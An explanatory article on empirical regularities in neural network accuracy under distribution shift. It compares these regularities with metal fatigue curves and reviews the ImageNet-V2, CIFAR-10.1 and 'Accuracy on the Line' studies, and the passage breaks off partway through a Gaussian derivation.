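# Empirical regularities in how neural networks degrade under distribution shift

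## Distribution shift, and what engineers get from a fatigue curve

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers train a model on and the data the model processes in use. Neural networks are programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts using examples. A network that sorts photographs, reads X-rays or continues a text usually does worse when the photographs, X-rays or texts come from somewhere new. It is hard to predict how much worse, which is a problem for a hospital that has to decide in advance whether to use the network.

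Some of the losses follow regular patterns across many models. Mechanical engineers have dealt with regular patterns of failure for well over a century. Their best-known tool is the fatigue curve, which plots the stress on a metal part against the number of load cycles it survives. They use it to take parts out of service before they crack. Judging whether the patterns in neural networks can be used in a similar way requires some machine learning vocabulary and an accurate understanding of the fatigue curve, which is less useful on its own than its neat shape suggests.

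### Accuracy at home and away

Developers normally judge a network on held-out data, which are examples they collected but set aside before training. The share of these that the trained network gets right is its in-distribution (ID) accuracy. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the same measure on data from a different source or under different conditions. Suppose an app names dishes from photographs, and its developers took all their photographs from restaurant websites. It might correctly name 95% of held-out restaurant photographs (its ID accuracy) and 80% of the pictures people take in their own kitchens (its OOD accuracy). Pictures from a school canteen or blurred pictures would give different OOD accuracies, so the figure always depends on both the network and the test set.

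Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, writes the error on the new data as the error on the old source plus a term for the change of distribution. Classical learning theory deals with the old source and how well a finite sample represents it. We can conclude nothing about the second term until we specify what has changed.

In covariate shift, the inputs X change, but the correct label Y for any given input stays the same. A phone app that learned to recognise cats from daytime pictures may fail at night, even though the correct label for a dark picture of a cat is still "cat". The distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, while the probability of each label given the input, P(Y|X), does not.

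Label shift occurs when the proportions of the labels, P(Y), change but the distribution of inputs for each label, P(X|Y), stays the same. For example, an app that predicts from symptoms whether a user has flu will have more users with flu in winter, but the symptoms of flu will not change.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), so that the same input now has a different right answer. For example, a mail filter has learned that its owner throws away advertisements for prams, but the owner is now expecting a child and wants to read them.

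The effect of label shift is the easiest to calculate. Suppose the flu app correctly classifies 90% of users with flu and 70% of users without it. If 10% of summer users have flu, its summer accuracy is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 70% = 72%. If half of winter users have flu, the same calculation gives 80%. Anyone who knew the winter proportion could have predicted this increase in advance. The calculation works only if flu looks the same in both seasons.

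Most real changes combine several kinds of shift. A new hospital may have a different scanner (covariate shift), sicker patients (label shift) and doctors who draw the line between normal and abnormal differently (concept shift). It will also lack any shortcut the network learned at the old hospital, such as a mark on the film that correlated with the diagnosis. Zhao calls the names of the shifts "diagnostic language, not guarantees", and thinks the most common mistake is to name a shift without checking that the part assumed to be stable really is.

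No theorem can determine in general how much a network's performance will degrade under a distribution shift. Suppose some kind of input never occurs in the training data but does occur in use. Imagine two worlds where the right answers are the same for everything in the training data but opposite for the missing kind. Because the training data are identical, training yields the same network in both worlds, and that network is wrong about the missing inputs in at least one of them.

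Theorems with assumptions do exist. The one Zhao treats as the cleanest starting point, due to Ben-David and collaborators, covers yes-or-no classification and says that

error on new data ≤ error on old data + D + λ.

Here, any two models in the class under study disagree at some rate on the old inputs and at some rate on the new ones. D is the largest gap between those two rates across all pairs of models, and computing it requires no labels. The term λ is the smallest combined error, old plus new, that any single model in the class can reach. Computing λ requires labels from the new setting, which a forecaster doesn't have. The inequality also gives only an upper bound. If the old error is 5%, D is 20% and λ is 4%, the new error is at most 29%, but 6% would be just as consistent with the theorem.

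The remaining option is to train many networks, measure their performance under many conditions, and look for a pattern. Nineteenth-century engineers were in much the same position with railway axles.

### The probit scale

Plots that compare ID and OOD accuracy often use the probit scale, which is based on the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The probit of an accuracy is the point on the curve's horizontal axis with that share of the area to its left. Half the area lies to the left of 0, so an accuracy of 50% maps to 0, and lower accuracies map to negative numbers (5% maps to −1.64).

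| Accuracy | Probit |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 84% | 0.99 |
| 90% | 1.28 |
| 95% | 1.64 |
| 99% | 2.33 |
| 99.9% | 3.09 |

Accuracy is rescaled because the same gain in percentage points can remove very different shares of a network's errors. Going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of the errors, while going from 94% to 99% removes five-sixths. On the probit scale, the first gain is 0.13 and the second is 0.77, about six times as large. The probit scale also has no upper limit, whereas any trend in raw accuracy has to flatten as it approaches 100%.

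A toy model shows how straight lines could arise. Suppose a network's score for the right answer is on average m above the threshold for a correct reply, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation s. The probit of its accuracy is then m/s. If a new setting doubles the noise for every network, every probit halves, so 90% accuracy becomes 74%, 95% becomes 79%, and 99% becomes 88%. These points form a straight line with slope one half on probit axes, but a curve on ordinary axes. Real networks need not behave this way, but the roughly linear trend that researchers find between ID and OOD accuracy is also on the probit scale.

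Because of the stretching, points near the top of a probit plot are noisier than they look to a reader who thinks in percentages. On a test set of 10,000 images, chance alone makes an accuracy near 50% uncertain by about half a percentage point, and one near 99% by only a tenth of a point. In probit units, the uncertainty is larger near 99%, at about 0.037 compared with 0.012 near 50%. A network with no errors cannot be shown on the plot.

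### Wöhler's axles and Basquin's line

Metal can break under a load it has carried thousands of times, a failure engineers call fatigue. Each repetition does a little damage. A crack starts, usually at a corner, hole or scratch, and grows until the part breaks. In 1842 a locomotive axle broke at Versailles and about 60 people died, according to *A History of Fatigue* (Schütz, 1996). Axles went on breaking for decades. The Prussian railway engineer August Wöhler later recalled that people had blamed crystallisation, "earth magnetism and other dark notions" before they accepted that the axles were too weak for their loads.

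Wöhler began by measuring the loads. In work published in 1858 and 1860, he fitted railway cars with a gauge that recorded the axle's largest bend on each trip as a scratch on a zinc plate, over 22,000 km of running. He then bent an axle with a dynamometer to find the force that produced a bend of that size, and got about 1.33 times the force from the standing weight of the car. He reasoned that the bearings would wear out after some 200,000 miles and that the worst bend came less than once a mile, so an axle that could take 200,000 such bends was good enough. He had no fatigue tests yet, so he had to estimate what load an axle would withstand for that long.

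He then ran the tests on machines he designed himself. In his final report, in 1870, he concluded that many repetitions of a stress can break metal even when each one is below the stress that would break it in a single pull. The amplitude, the size of the swing between high and low stress, matters most, though a steady pull on top of the swing also makes failure more likely.

Wöhler published tables. His successor in Berlin plotted them, and in 1910 the American engineer O. H. Basquin found that with logarithms on both axes the points for finite lives lay near a straight line. A straight line on such axes is a power law:

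N = A / Sᵏ

where S is the stress amplitude, N the number of cycles to failure, and A and k are constants that come from tests. (Basquin wrote it the other way round, with stress as a power of life.) Most of the data behind his constants, as Schütz points out, were still Wöhler's, and by then at least 40 years old. Engineers call the plot an S–N curve, for stress and number of cycles.

If k = 5 and a part lasts 100,000 cycles at a stress of 200 megapascals, halving the stress multiplies its life by 2⁵ = 32, to 3.2 million cycles. Raising the stress by 10% instead multiplies its life by 1/1.1⁵ = 0.62, to about 62,000 cycles. Small errors in the stress therefore cause large errors in the predicted life. If an engineer knows the stress only to within 10% either way, the life could be anywhere from 0.62 to 1.69 times the estimate. The US Federal Aviation Administration similarly warns in its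 guidance for small aircraft, *Fatigue, Fail-Safe, and Damage Tolerance Evaluation of Metallic Structure* (2005), that a 1% rise in stress can shorten the expected life by more than 5%, which corresponds to an exponent a little above 5.

### Mixed loads, scatter and safety factors

A wing undergoes stresses of different sizes from gusts, turns, landings and bumps on the taxiway. Engineers usually add up the damage with Miner's rule, which Arvid Palmgren proposed in 1924 and M. A. Miner proposed again in 1945. According to TWI, a British welding research institute, the rule says that a part that would last N cycles at some stress has used up n/N of its life after n cycles at that stress, and its life is over when the fractions for all the stresses sum to 1.

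The part from the example has done 50,000 of a possible 100,000 cycles at 200 megapascals, which uses half its life. It has also done 800,000 of a possible 3.2 million cycles at 100 megapascals, which uses another quarter. The remaining quarter would last about 15,500 cycles at 220 megapascals.

Miner's rule is crude. Its sum is the same whatever order the loads arrive in, but in real metal the order matters. One heavy pull can leave the material around a crack tip compressed, which slows the crack's growth for a while. TWI describes the rule as imprecise but generally safe, and says it has since been superseded. Schütz writes that Miner attached so many restrictions to the rule that nobody could have applied it in practice had they heeded them, and that Miner himself later disregarded them.

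Parts made from the same drawing fail at different times under the same loads, a variation called scatter. In the 1930s, the German researcher Müller-Stock ran almost 300 fatigue tests and found that the logarithms of the lives fit a normal distribution, though the lives themselves did not. *Development of a Scatter Factor Applicable to Aircraft Fatigue Life*, a 1966 symposium paper, reviewed many more tests and also found the log-normal distribution applicable. It used the spread to derive a number by which to divide a tested life.

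The FAA calls that divisor a scatter factor. Suppose that the base-10 logarithms of the lives have a standard deviation of 0.15 and that the median life is 100,000 cycles. A life three standard deviations below the median is shorter by a factor of 10^0.45, or about 2.8. An operator who retires every part at 35,500 cycles should see about one part in 740 crack before then. People also fly some aircraft more roughly than others, so the FAA adds 1.5 standard deviations to the average frequency of the loads. Wöhler had allowed for the same uncertainty more crudely, with one factor of two on static strength and another factor of two on fatigue strength. At an exponent of 5, halving the stress multiplies the life by 32, which allows for a good deal of scatter.

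### Where the curve stops working

Basquin's line is a fit to test results, not a derivation from the physics of metal, and it holds for conditions like those of the tests. A and k differ between alloys. Cracks start sooner on a rough surface than on a polished one, and they grow faster in damp air or salt. Shape also matters a great deal, because stress concentrates at notches and holes. Between the wars, the metallurgist August Thum ran a huge programme of tests on actual components because he thought it hard, perhaps impossible, to carry results over from plain test bars. Engineers have a correction factor for notches, but Thum, who devised it, called it a "crutch with which one can limp" from the smooth specimen to the notched part, and Schütz held in 1996 that the difficulty was as real as ever. The FAA therefore accepts a life calculated from S–N data only if the data come from similar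 structures or the applicant has adjusted them for the differences.

Extrapolating a fatigue curve can also mislead. Tests run to far more cycles than earlier ones suggest that no metal has a fatigue limit, a stress below which it survives any number of cycles. Engineers long believed that some steels have one, and the question is still in dispute.

A fatigue test can also mislead when the specimen's history differs from that of the parts in service. In 1953 de Havilland fatigue-tested a prototype fuselage of the Comet, the first jet airliner, and it lasted 16,000 pressure cycles. The company had earlier pumped that fuselage up to twice its working pressure, which had hardened the metal at the window corners. Production aircraft had never had that overload, and two of them broke up in the air in 1954 after 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights (FAA, *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*).

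Errors of this kind also affected military aircraft. The American B-47 bomber entered service after static tests but no fatigue test, and in March and April 1958 four of them suffered catastrophic fatigue failures, two after fewer than 1,300 flying hours. *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016) describes how airliner designers dealt with the general problem. Cracks sometimes appeared much earlier than the analysis had indicated, and a predicted life short enough to guarantee safety was too short to be economic. From the late 1950s designers therefore also built structures that could carry their loads with one member broken and that gave inspectors enough access to find the damage in time. They still used the fatigue curve but no longer relied on it alone. Such a backup is impractical for some parts, such as landing gear, which is mostly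 still retired at the end of its predicted life.

### Five requirements of a failure law

The straight-line fit is the least important part of what makes an S–N curve useful, since many things fall on straight lines. The fatigue case suggests five requirements for any regularity intended as a law of failure.

1. There is a load, and people can measure it independently of the failure. Wöhler's zinc plates recorded the bending of axles that had not broken. If the only way to tell that a shift is large is to see how much accuracy a network lost, then "large shifts cause large losses" is true by definition and predicts nothing.

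2. The prediction comes before the exposure. An engineer writes down a retirement date while the part is still new. A curve that someone draws afterwards through the failures may describe them very well and still be no help with the next one.

3. The scatter is known. A typical life of 100,000 cycles is useless for setting a date until someone adds how far individual parts stray from it. With networks the spread could come from the random start of training, from the choice of model or from the place of use, and these need not be equally large.

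4. The regularity carries over to units that nobody has tested. A fatigue test usually ruins the specimen, so its value lies entirely in what it implies for the other parts. British rules have required since July 1956 that the fatigue test of a pressure cabin use one with no earlier strength tests behind it, so that it resembles the cabins that will fly. For a neural network the untested unit may be a new model in a familiar hospital or a familiar model in a new hospital, and a pattern that holds for one may fail for the other.

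5. The limits are stated. The user knows for which materials, stresses and surroundings the fit has support, and can tell when a case falls outside them. Miner's restrictions were of this sort, and so is the FAA's condition about similar structures.

Metal fatigue meets the fourth requirement only with effort, and engineers need inspections to catch some of what the curve misses, so the standard is practical rather than perfect. The final section applies these five requirements to the neural-network cases.

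## New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2018, researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same two test sets for almost ten years. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 pixels wide, in ten classes such as cat, frog and truck. Its test set contains 10,000 of these pictures. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, from dog breeds to desks, and most papers report accuracy on its 50,000 validation images.

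Reusing a test set can make its scores misleading. Suppose 100 networks each have a true accuracy of 90%. On 10,000 images, chance alone makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, so the best of the 100 will typically score about 90.8%. If researchers publish that network, build the next 100 from it and again keep the best, the record can rise even if no network's true accuracy improves. This is called adaptive overfitting, and it was widely considered a serious danger for the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. Researchers could check for it by collecting new images using the original procedure and seeing whether networks scored as well on them.

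### Following the old recipes

In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) started with the smaller dataset and built a new test set for it, now called CIFAR-10.1. The makers of CIFAR-10 had drawn on Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures that search engines had returned for some 75,000 keywords, and had paid students to pick out suitable ones. Recht and colleagues found the keyword behind every CIFAR-10 image and matched the proportions in their new set. The most common keyword in the airplane class was "stealth bomber", for example, so a new set full of airliners would have been a different test. One author then chose about 9,000 candidates, as the students had, and another removed the doubtful ones, as the original researchers had. They removed near-duplicates, sampled about 2,000 images, and ran no classifier on any of them until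 the set was complete.

All 30 classifiers did worse on the new images. The accuracy of VGG and ResNet, two widely used network designs, fell from about 93% to about 85%, and that of the best network fell from 97.1% to 93.0%.

A year later, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did the same for ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* and added more models to the CIFAR-10 comparison. Like the original team, they took photographs from Flickr and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to check the labels. They also kept to a similar range of upload dates. The new test set, ImageNet-V2, has ten images for each of the 1,000 classes. Top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which a model's first guess matches the label, fell by about 11 to 14 points. The best model's top-5 accuracy, which allows five guesses per image, fell by 6 points, to roughly the level the field had reached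 five years earlier.

The table gives some of the accuracies that Recht and colleagues published. The last column converts each drop to the probit scale.

| Test set | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop (points) | Drop (probits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment (best) | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
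| ImageNet | Fisher vectors (not a deep network) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 0.32 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet (best) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |

The ranking of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet the first-placed model dropped to third and the fourth rose to first, while AlexNet stayed in 64th place. In percentages, the new accuracies lie close to straight lines:

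CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × old − 72.7

ImageNet: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

The 95% confidence interval for the slope is 1.63 to 1.76 for CIFAR-10 and 1.07 to 1.19 for ImageNet. A slope above 1 means that each point of accuracy gained on the old images came with a gain of more than one point on the new ones. Someone who had tested a few dozen models on both sets could forecast the next model's new score quite well from its old one. But nobody could have worked out the line, or predicted that 93% would become 85%, from the old test set alone.

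### Why the points might fall on a line

The slope of 1.69 depends heavily on the percentage scale. On the probit scale, the weakest and strongest CIFAR-10 models in the table lose almost exactly the same amount. Recht and colleagues also got better linear fits with probits, and give a simple model of how such a line could arise.

Suppose each model has a skill s and each image a difficulty τ, and the model gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ converts a probit back into a percentage. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, averaging over the images gives

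probit of accuracy = (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1).

The probit accuracy on each test set is then a linear function of the same skill s, so the two probit accuracies are linearly related. The slope is √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1), where subscript 1 refers to the old set and 2 to the new. If the new images are harder on average but vary equally in difficulty, the slope is 1 and every model loses the same number of probits, roughly as in the table. Recht and colleagues offer this model as an illustration and warn against treating it as the true explanation.

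### Why test-set reuse is an unlikely cause

Accuracy could drop from the old test set to the new one because of chance, adaptive overfitting to the old images, or a difference between the old and new images. Chance is too small to explain the drop, since accuracy measured on 10,000 images is precise to within about one percentage point.

If models had overfit the old test set, the later ones should have lost the most accuracy on the new images, because they came from more rounds of selection on the old set. The line would then have flattened towards the top. Recht and colleagues found no flattening on either dataset. Later models lost fewer percentage points than earlier ones, and even in probits they lost about the same amount.

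This doesn't rule out that reusing the test set had inflated every model's score on it by the same amount. For CIFAR-10, another experiment makes that unlikely too. They retrained three networks five times each, holding out a different fifth of the old training images each time and training on the other four fifths plus the old test set. Nobody had picked a design for its score on those held-out images, yet VGG got 93.5% to 94.0% of them right. If overfitting to the official test images had caused VGG's drop to 85% on the new test set, its score should have fallen here as well.

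Other explanations for the drop also failed. About 8% of the old CIFAR-10 test images had a near-duplicate in the training data, but this could account for at most one point. Retuning VGG's training settings raised its accuracy on the new test set only from 85.3% to 85.8%. Adding about 1,000 of the new images to the training data raised it from 84.9% to 85.1% in one run and 85.4% in another. Recht and colleagues also trained networks to tell old test images from new ones, but the best was right only 53.1% of the time, barely better than chance, even though the same shift lowered common networks' accuracy by 8 points.

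This design would miss overfitting to quirks of the original labelling procedure. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) describes new labels for the ImageNet validation images, which showed that some of the apparent progress came from fitting such quirks. A replication that copies the procedure will copy many of them, so a model that has learned them will keep its advantage.

### Selection frequency

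The remaining possible explanation was that the old and new images differed. For ImageNet, each Mechanical Turk worker saw a grid of 48 pictures with the definition of a class and clicked on those that belonged to it. A picture's selection frequency is the share of workers who clicked on it. A clear photograph of a goldfish might get 100%, and a blurred orange shape behind some weeds perhaps 40%.

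Recht and colleagues made three test sets from the same pool of Flickr candidates. For the first, ImageNet-V2 proper, they matched the distribution of selection frequencies in each class to that of the old images. The average selection frequency was 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the old set, and models lost 11.8 points on average. For the second, they required a selection frequency of at least 0.7. The average rose to 0.85, and models lost only 3.2 points. For the third, they took the ten most-selected images in each class. The average was 0.93, and models scored 2.1 points higher than on the old images.

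All three test sets had been checked by hand to remove wrong labels, but accuracy still varied by 14 percentage points depending on which set was used. That is about the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks developed after AlexNet.

Selection frequency is somewhat like a load, because people can measure it without running a network, and accuracy falls as selection frequency falls. But ImageNet-V2 had a slightly higher average selection frequency than the original, so by this measure it should have been no harder. Models still lost almost 12 points of accuracy on it.

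### The bias that Engstrom and colleagues found

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the discrepancy to noise in the measured frequencies. Only about ten workers had seen each image, so an image with a measured frequency of 0.7 might have a true frequency of 0.6 or 0.8. These errors average out over all images, but not over images selected by their measured frequency.

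They explain this with an analogy to two piles of coins, one of rigged coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If every coin is flipped ten times, about one in 1,000 of the fair coins will land heads every time. These have the same record as the rigged coins, but about half of them will land tails on the next flip. The Flickr candidates were like the fair coins. Most had not been filtered for quality, so a high measured frequency was more often than not due to luck. The old ImageNet images had already passed a filter, so a high measured frequency was more likely to be accurate for them.

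In a simplified model, Engstrom and colleagues show that matching on n workers' answers produces a new test set in which a share n/(n + α + β) has the selection frequencies of ImageNet and the rest has those of the unfiltered pool. Here α and β describe the shape of the pool's distribution. If α = β = 2, the share with ImageNet's frequencies is 10/14, or 71%, with ten workers and 91% with 40.

They then showed both sets of images to 40 new workers each, after screening the workers for reliability. The old images averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, so the ImageNet-V2 images were less recognisable on average. The original data also supported this conclusion. When they repeated the matching with five workers' answers instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 points to 14, as expected with more noise.

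To see how much of the drop this explained, Engstrom and colleagues reweighted the new images to match the selection frequencies of the old ones. With the new measurements, the average gap shrank from 11.7 points to 5.7. Measurements from forty workers are still noisy, and a standard correction for small samples reduced the gap to 4.6 points. A fuller statistical model of the noise gave their final estimate of 3.6 ± 1.5 points. The slope of the line, with accuracies in percentages, also fell from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09. The corrected data no longer show that better models lose less accuracy, but accuracy on the new test set still rises linearly with accuracy on the old one.

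Part of the remaining 3.6 points may also be an artefact, because the model doesn't account for some workers clicking more readily than others. Another possible reason is that two groups of workers, years apart, had approved the old images, while only one group had approved the new ones.

Engstrom and colleagues largely explained where the shift came from, but networks still score about 12 points lower on ImageNet-V2 than on the original ImageNet. The researchers regard a difference in selection frequency as a distribution shift worth studying in its own right.

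### How people score on the same images

If the new images are harder to recognise, people should do worse on them too. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tested this over about a year in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. They first had to correct the scoring, because top-1 accuracy accepts only one label per image. If a photograph labelled "desk" also shows a monitor and a mug, both ImageNet classes, the answer "monitor" counts as an error. Three of the researchers marked as right or wrong each of the 182,597 distinct predictions that 72 models had made on some 40,000 images. About 18% of the old images they reviewed had more than one right answer.

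Five of the authors then practised on other ImageNet images, wrote a guide to the classes, and labelled 1,000 old and 1,000 new images in shuffled order. They scored 91.9% to 97.3% on the old images and 91.1% to 96.7% on the new ones, and no one's two scores differed by more than 0.9 points. Under the same scoring, ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 8.4 points and that of the two strongest models fell by 5.3 and 5.9.

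With only 1,000 images from each test set, a real drop of a point or two in human accuracy could go unnoticed. Three of the five participants had also seen the test images during the earlier review, although they then avoided them for six months. The two who had not seen them had gaps of 0.9 and 0.7 points, so memory probably does not explain the result. The result is also consistent with an earlier CIFAR-10 trial by Recht and colleagues, in which nine graduate students labelled the images that were hardest for models in each set and scored an average of 0.8 points higher on the new ones.

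The Mechanical Turk workers found the new ImageNet images less recognisable than the originals, but the five labellers did not. The workers were clicking through grids of 48 images for a few cents, while the labellers had a guide, weeks of practice and typically 26 seconds per image. A picture can be hard to recognise at a glance but easy with some care, and the networks had trouble with the pictures that are hard at a glance.

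In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), who include Recht, Schmidt and Shankar from the original team, cite the human scores as evidence that the gap is a real weakness. If people can do equally well on both sets, so could an ideal classifier, however the difference between the sets arose. This fairly answers anyone who dismisses the drop as a sampling accident, but it does not refute the correction by Engstrom and colleagues.

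*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) compares 315 models on the two sets and attributes the drop largely to scoring with one label per image, since the drop shrinks when any valid label counts. The scores from Shankar and colleagues support the weaker claim that single-label scoring explains part of the drop. Their models lost 5 to 8 points with all valid labels allowed, which is less than 11 to 14 but still far more than the people lost.

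People no longer have a clear lead over models in accuracy itself. *When does dough become a bagel?* reports that the best models have since passed 97% on the original ImageNet images when an image can have more than one correct label, and that nearly half of their supposed mistakes were acceptable answers when reviewed.

### Digits and reading comprehension

Two other replications from the same years also found little sign of adaptive overfitting. Chhavi Yadav and Léon Bottou reconstructed 50,000 test images that the makers of MNIST, a 1990s set of handwritten digits, had never distributed. Classifiers' error rates on these images differed slightly from those on the original test set, but their ranking stayed broadly the same. John Miller and colleagues wrote new questions for SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia articles. Models did about as well as before on new Wikipedia passages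 but worse on newspaper articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. Researchers have since repeated the experiment with GSM1k, a test of school arithmetic, and have looked for the same straight line under many shifts much larger than a change of annotators.

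## Accuracy on the line across thousands of models

CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2 are close copies of older test sets, and nearly all the models first tested on them were convolutional networks, then the standard design for images. The straight lines might have appeared only under those conditions. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for them under larger shifts and with many more kinds of model.

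For each shift, "Accuracy on the Line" trained many models on data from one source, measured each model's accuracy on held-out data from that source and on data from a second source, and plotted one accuracy against the other on probit axes. In total, it trained more than 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 evaluations, many of them on partly trained models. Some of the methods were much older than deep learning, such as nearest neighbours, which gives a new image the label of the training images most similar to it. The newest were vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

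### The shifts and the fits

CIFAR-10.2 is another re-collection of CIFAR-10, with different annotators. CINIC-10 and STL-10 have the same classes as CIFAR-10 (except that STL-10 has monkeys instead of frogs), but their images come from ImageNet. CIFAR-10-C consists of the original test images with artificial corruptions such as fog. In YCB-Objects, a model predicts the position and orientation of an object in a computer-generated scene, and the new scenes have different background textures. The satellite and wildlife shifts come from WILDS, a collection of shifts from real applications.

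The table gives R² for each fit, the share of the variation in OOD scores (in probits) that the line accounts for. R² would be 1 if every point were exactly on the line.

| Training data | New data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 0.995 | 456 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 0.990 | 790 |
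| CIFAR-10 | Changed brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| YCB-Objects | New textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

A high R² is partly due to the wide range of accuracy among the models. Suppose the OOD scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 probits. With an R² of 0.99, the typical prediction error is then 0.08 probits, or almost 2 percentage points for a model near 85% accuracy. That is accurate enough to rank most models, but the difference between two good models may be smaller than this error.

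The satellite models classify the use of a building or piece of land, such as "shopping mall" or "road bridge". They were trained on 76,863 images from 2002 to 2013, and the OOD test images date from 2016 to 2018. The OOD score is a model's accuracy in the region where it does worst, usually Africa. A line still fits well when both the period and the mix of regions change.

The wildlife models had to name the animal, if any, in photographs from automatic cameras. They were trained on photographs from 243 cameras and tested on photographs from 48 others, which had different angles, lighting and backgrounds. The score is macro F1, which accounts for both missed animals and false sightings for each species and averages over species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. Many species have ten or fewer test photographs, which makes the scores noisy and probably explains part of the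 weak fit for models trained from scratch.

In the wildlife data, the line also depends on how researchers measure ID performance. The cameras take pictures in bursts, and in an earlier version of the dataset, pictures from the same burst could end up in both the training set and the ID test set. A model could therefore score well on the ID test by recognising a scene nearly identical to one it had trained on. ID and OOD scores were much more weakly related in that version. Models pretrained on ImageNet had similar ID scores but very different OOD scores, so their points formed a nearly vertical band.

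### Training changes that move a model along the line

Miller and colleagues kept CIFAR-10 as the training source and varied other model and training choices one group at a time, using a linear classifier, a random-feature model and a ResNet. They varied the ResNet's depth from 18 to 101 layers, the learning rate from 0.00001 to 10, and the penalties that keep a model's weights small. They also tested the ResNets after each of 350 passes through the training data, and trained all three kinds of model on subsets of 1,000 to 40,000 of the 50,000 training images.

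All of these changes affected accuracy, some greatly, but the models stayed on the line found earlier for CIFAR-10.2, with an R² of 0.99 for each group of changes. The same was true for CINIC-10 and for fog. On the satellite images, R² was above 0.99 for average accuracy and above 0.91 for accuracy in the worst region.

A partly trained ResNet and a fully trained older method with the same ID accuracy therefore have about the same OOD accuracy under these shifts. Raising ID accuracy in any of the usual ways also raises OOD accuracy, but generally no higher than the line predicts. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, was an exception. Pretrained wildlife models that used it tended to have higher OOD accuracy than those with the same ID accuracy that did not, although the best models did not use it.

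Miller and colleagues put their finding as a conjecture. For a shift such as CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1,

OOD accuracy = Φ(slope × probit of ID accuracy + offset)

to within one percentage point, for every model that learns by minimising its average error on the original training data alone. As before, Φ converts a probit back into a percentage.

A model that breaks this rule is easy to build, though not useful. VGG scored 93.0% on the old CIFAR-10 test set and 84.9% on the new one. Replacing a random half of its predictions with random guesses among the ten classes would lower those scores to 51.5% and about 47.5%. The CIFAR-10 models in the earlier table all lost about 0.45 probits, which would take a model from 51.5% to 34%. The altered VGG is therefore 13 points above the line, so the line describes the models that people actually train and is not a mathematical necessity.

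### Bounds that limit the gap

The learning-theory bound on the new error, with its terms D and λ, comes from *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009). One of the paper's examples is a spam filter trained on existing users' mail that has to work for a new user, whose mail is different.

They show how to estimate a divergence like D from unlabelled data by marking every old input 0 and every new input 1, then training a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The more accurate the classifier, the larger the estimated divergence. When Recht and colleagues ran a similar check on CIFAR-10, their networks could hardly tell old images from new, so by this measure the shift looked small. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls the other term, λ, "nonestimable" because it depends on labels from the new setting.

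Even when both terms are known, a bound of this kind limits only the gap between the two accuracies. On a plot, it is a band around the diagonal where the two are equal. On CIFAR-10, the random-feature model lost 12.5 points, so a bound that holds for all the models must allow a gap at least that large. For VGG, which scored 93.0% on the old images, such a bound allows any score from 80.5% to 100% on the new ones.

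The line is compatible with such a bound but far more specific. Miller and colleagues point out that the bounds make OOD accuracy highly predictable only when it is nearly equal to ID accuracy. In their experiments, OOD accuracy was often far from ID accuracy but still predictable. However, the bounds hold for any distributions, while the line was observed on particular ones.

### A Gaussian model of the line

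Miller and colleagues analysed a simple artificial problem to show how such a line can arise. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input x, which is a list of d numbers. In the original data, x is y·μ plus normal noise with standard deviation σ in every direction. The vector μ is the average position of the positive class, and −μ is the average position of the negative class.

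The shift changes both the position and the noise:

μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ

If α is below 1, the two classes move closer together. If γ is above 1, the noise increases. Δ is a random unit vector, and β sets how far the classes move in that direction.

A linear classifier has a list of weights w. It multiplies each input number by its weight, adds up the results and answers +1 if the total is positive. For a positive example, the total is normally distributed with mean w·μ and standard deviation |w|σ, where |w| is the length of w. The classifier is right when the total is above zero, so

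probit of ID accuracy = w·μ / (|w|σ).

Putting μ′ and σ′ into the same formula gives

probit of OOD accuracy = (α/γ) × probit of ID accuracy + (β/γσ) × (w·Δ/|w|).

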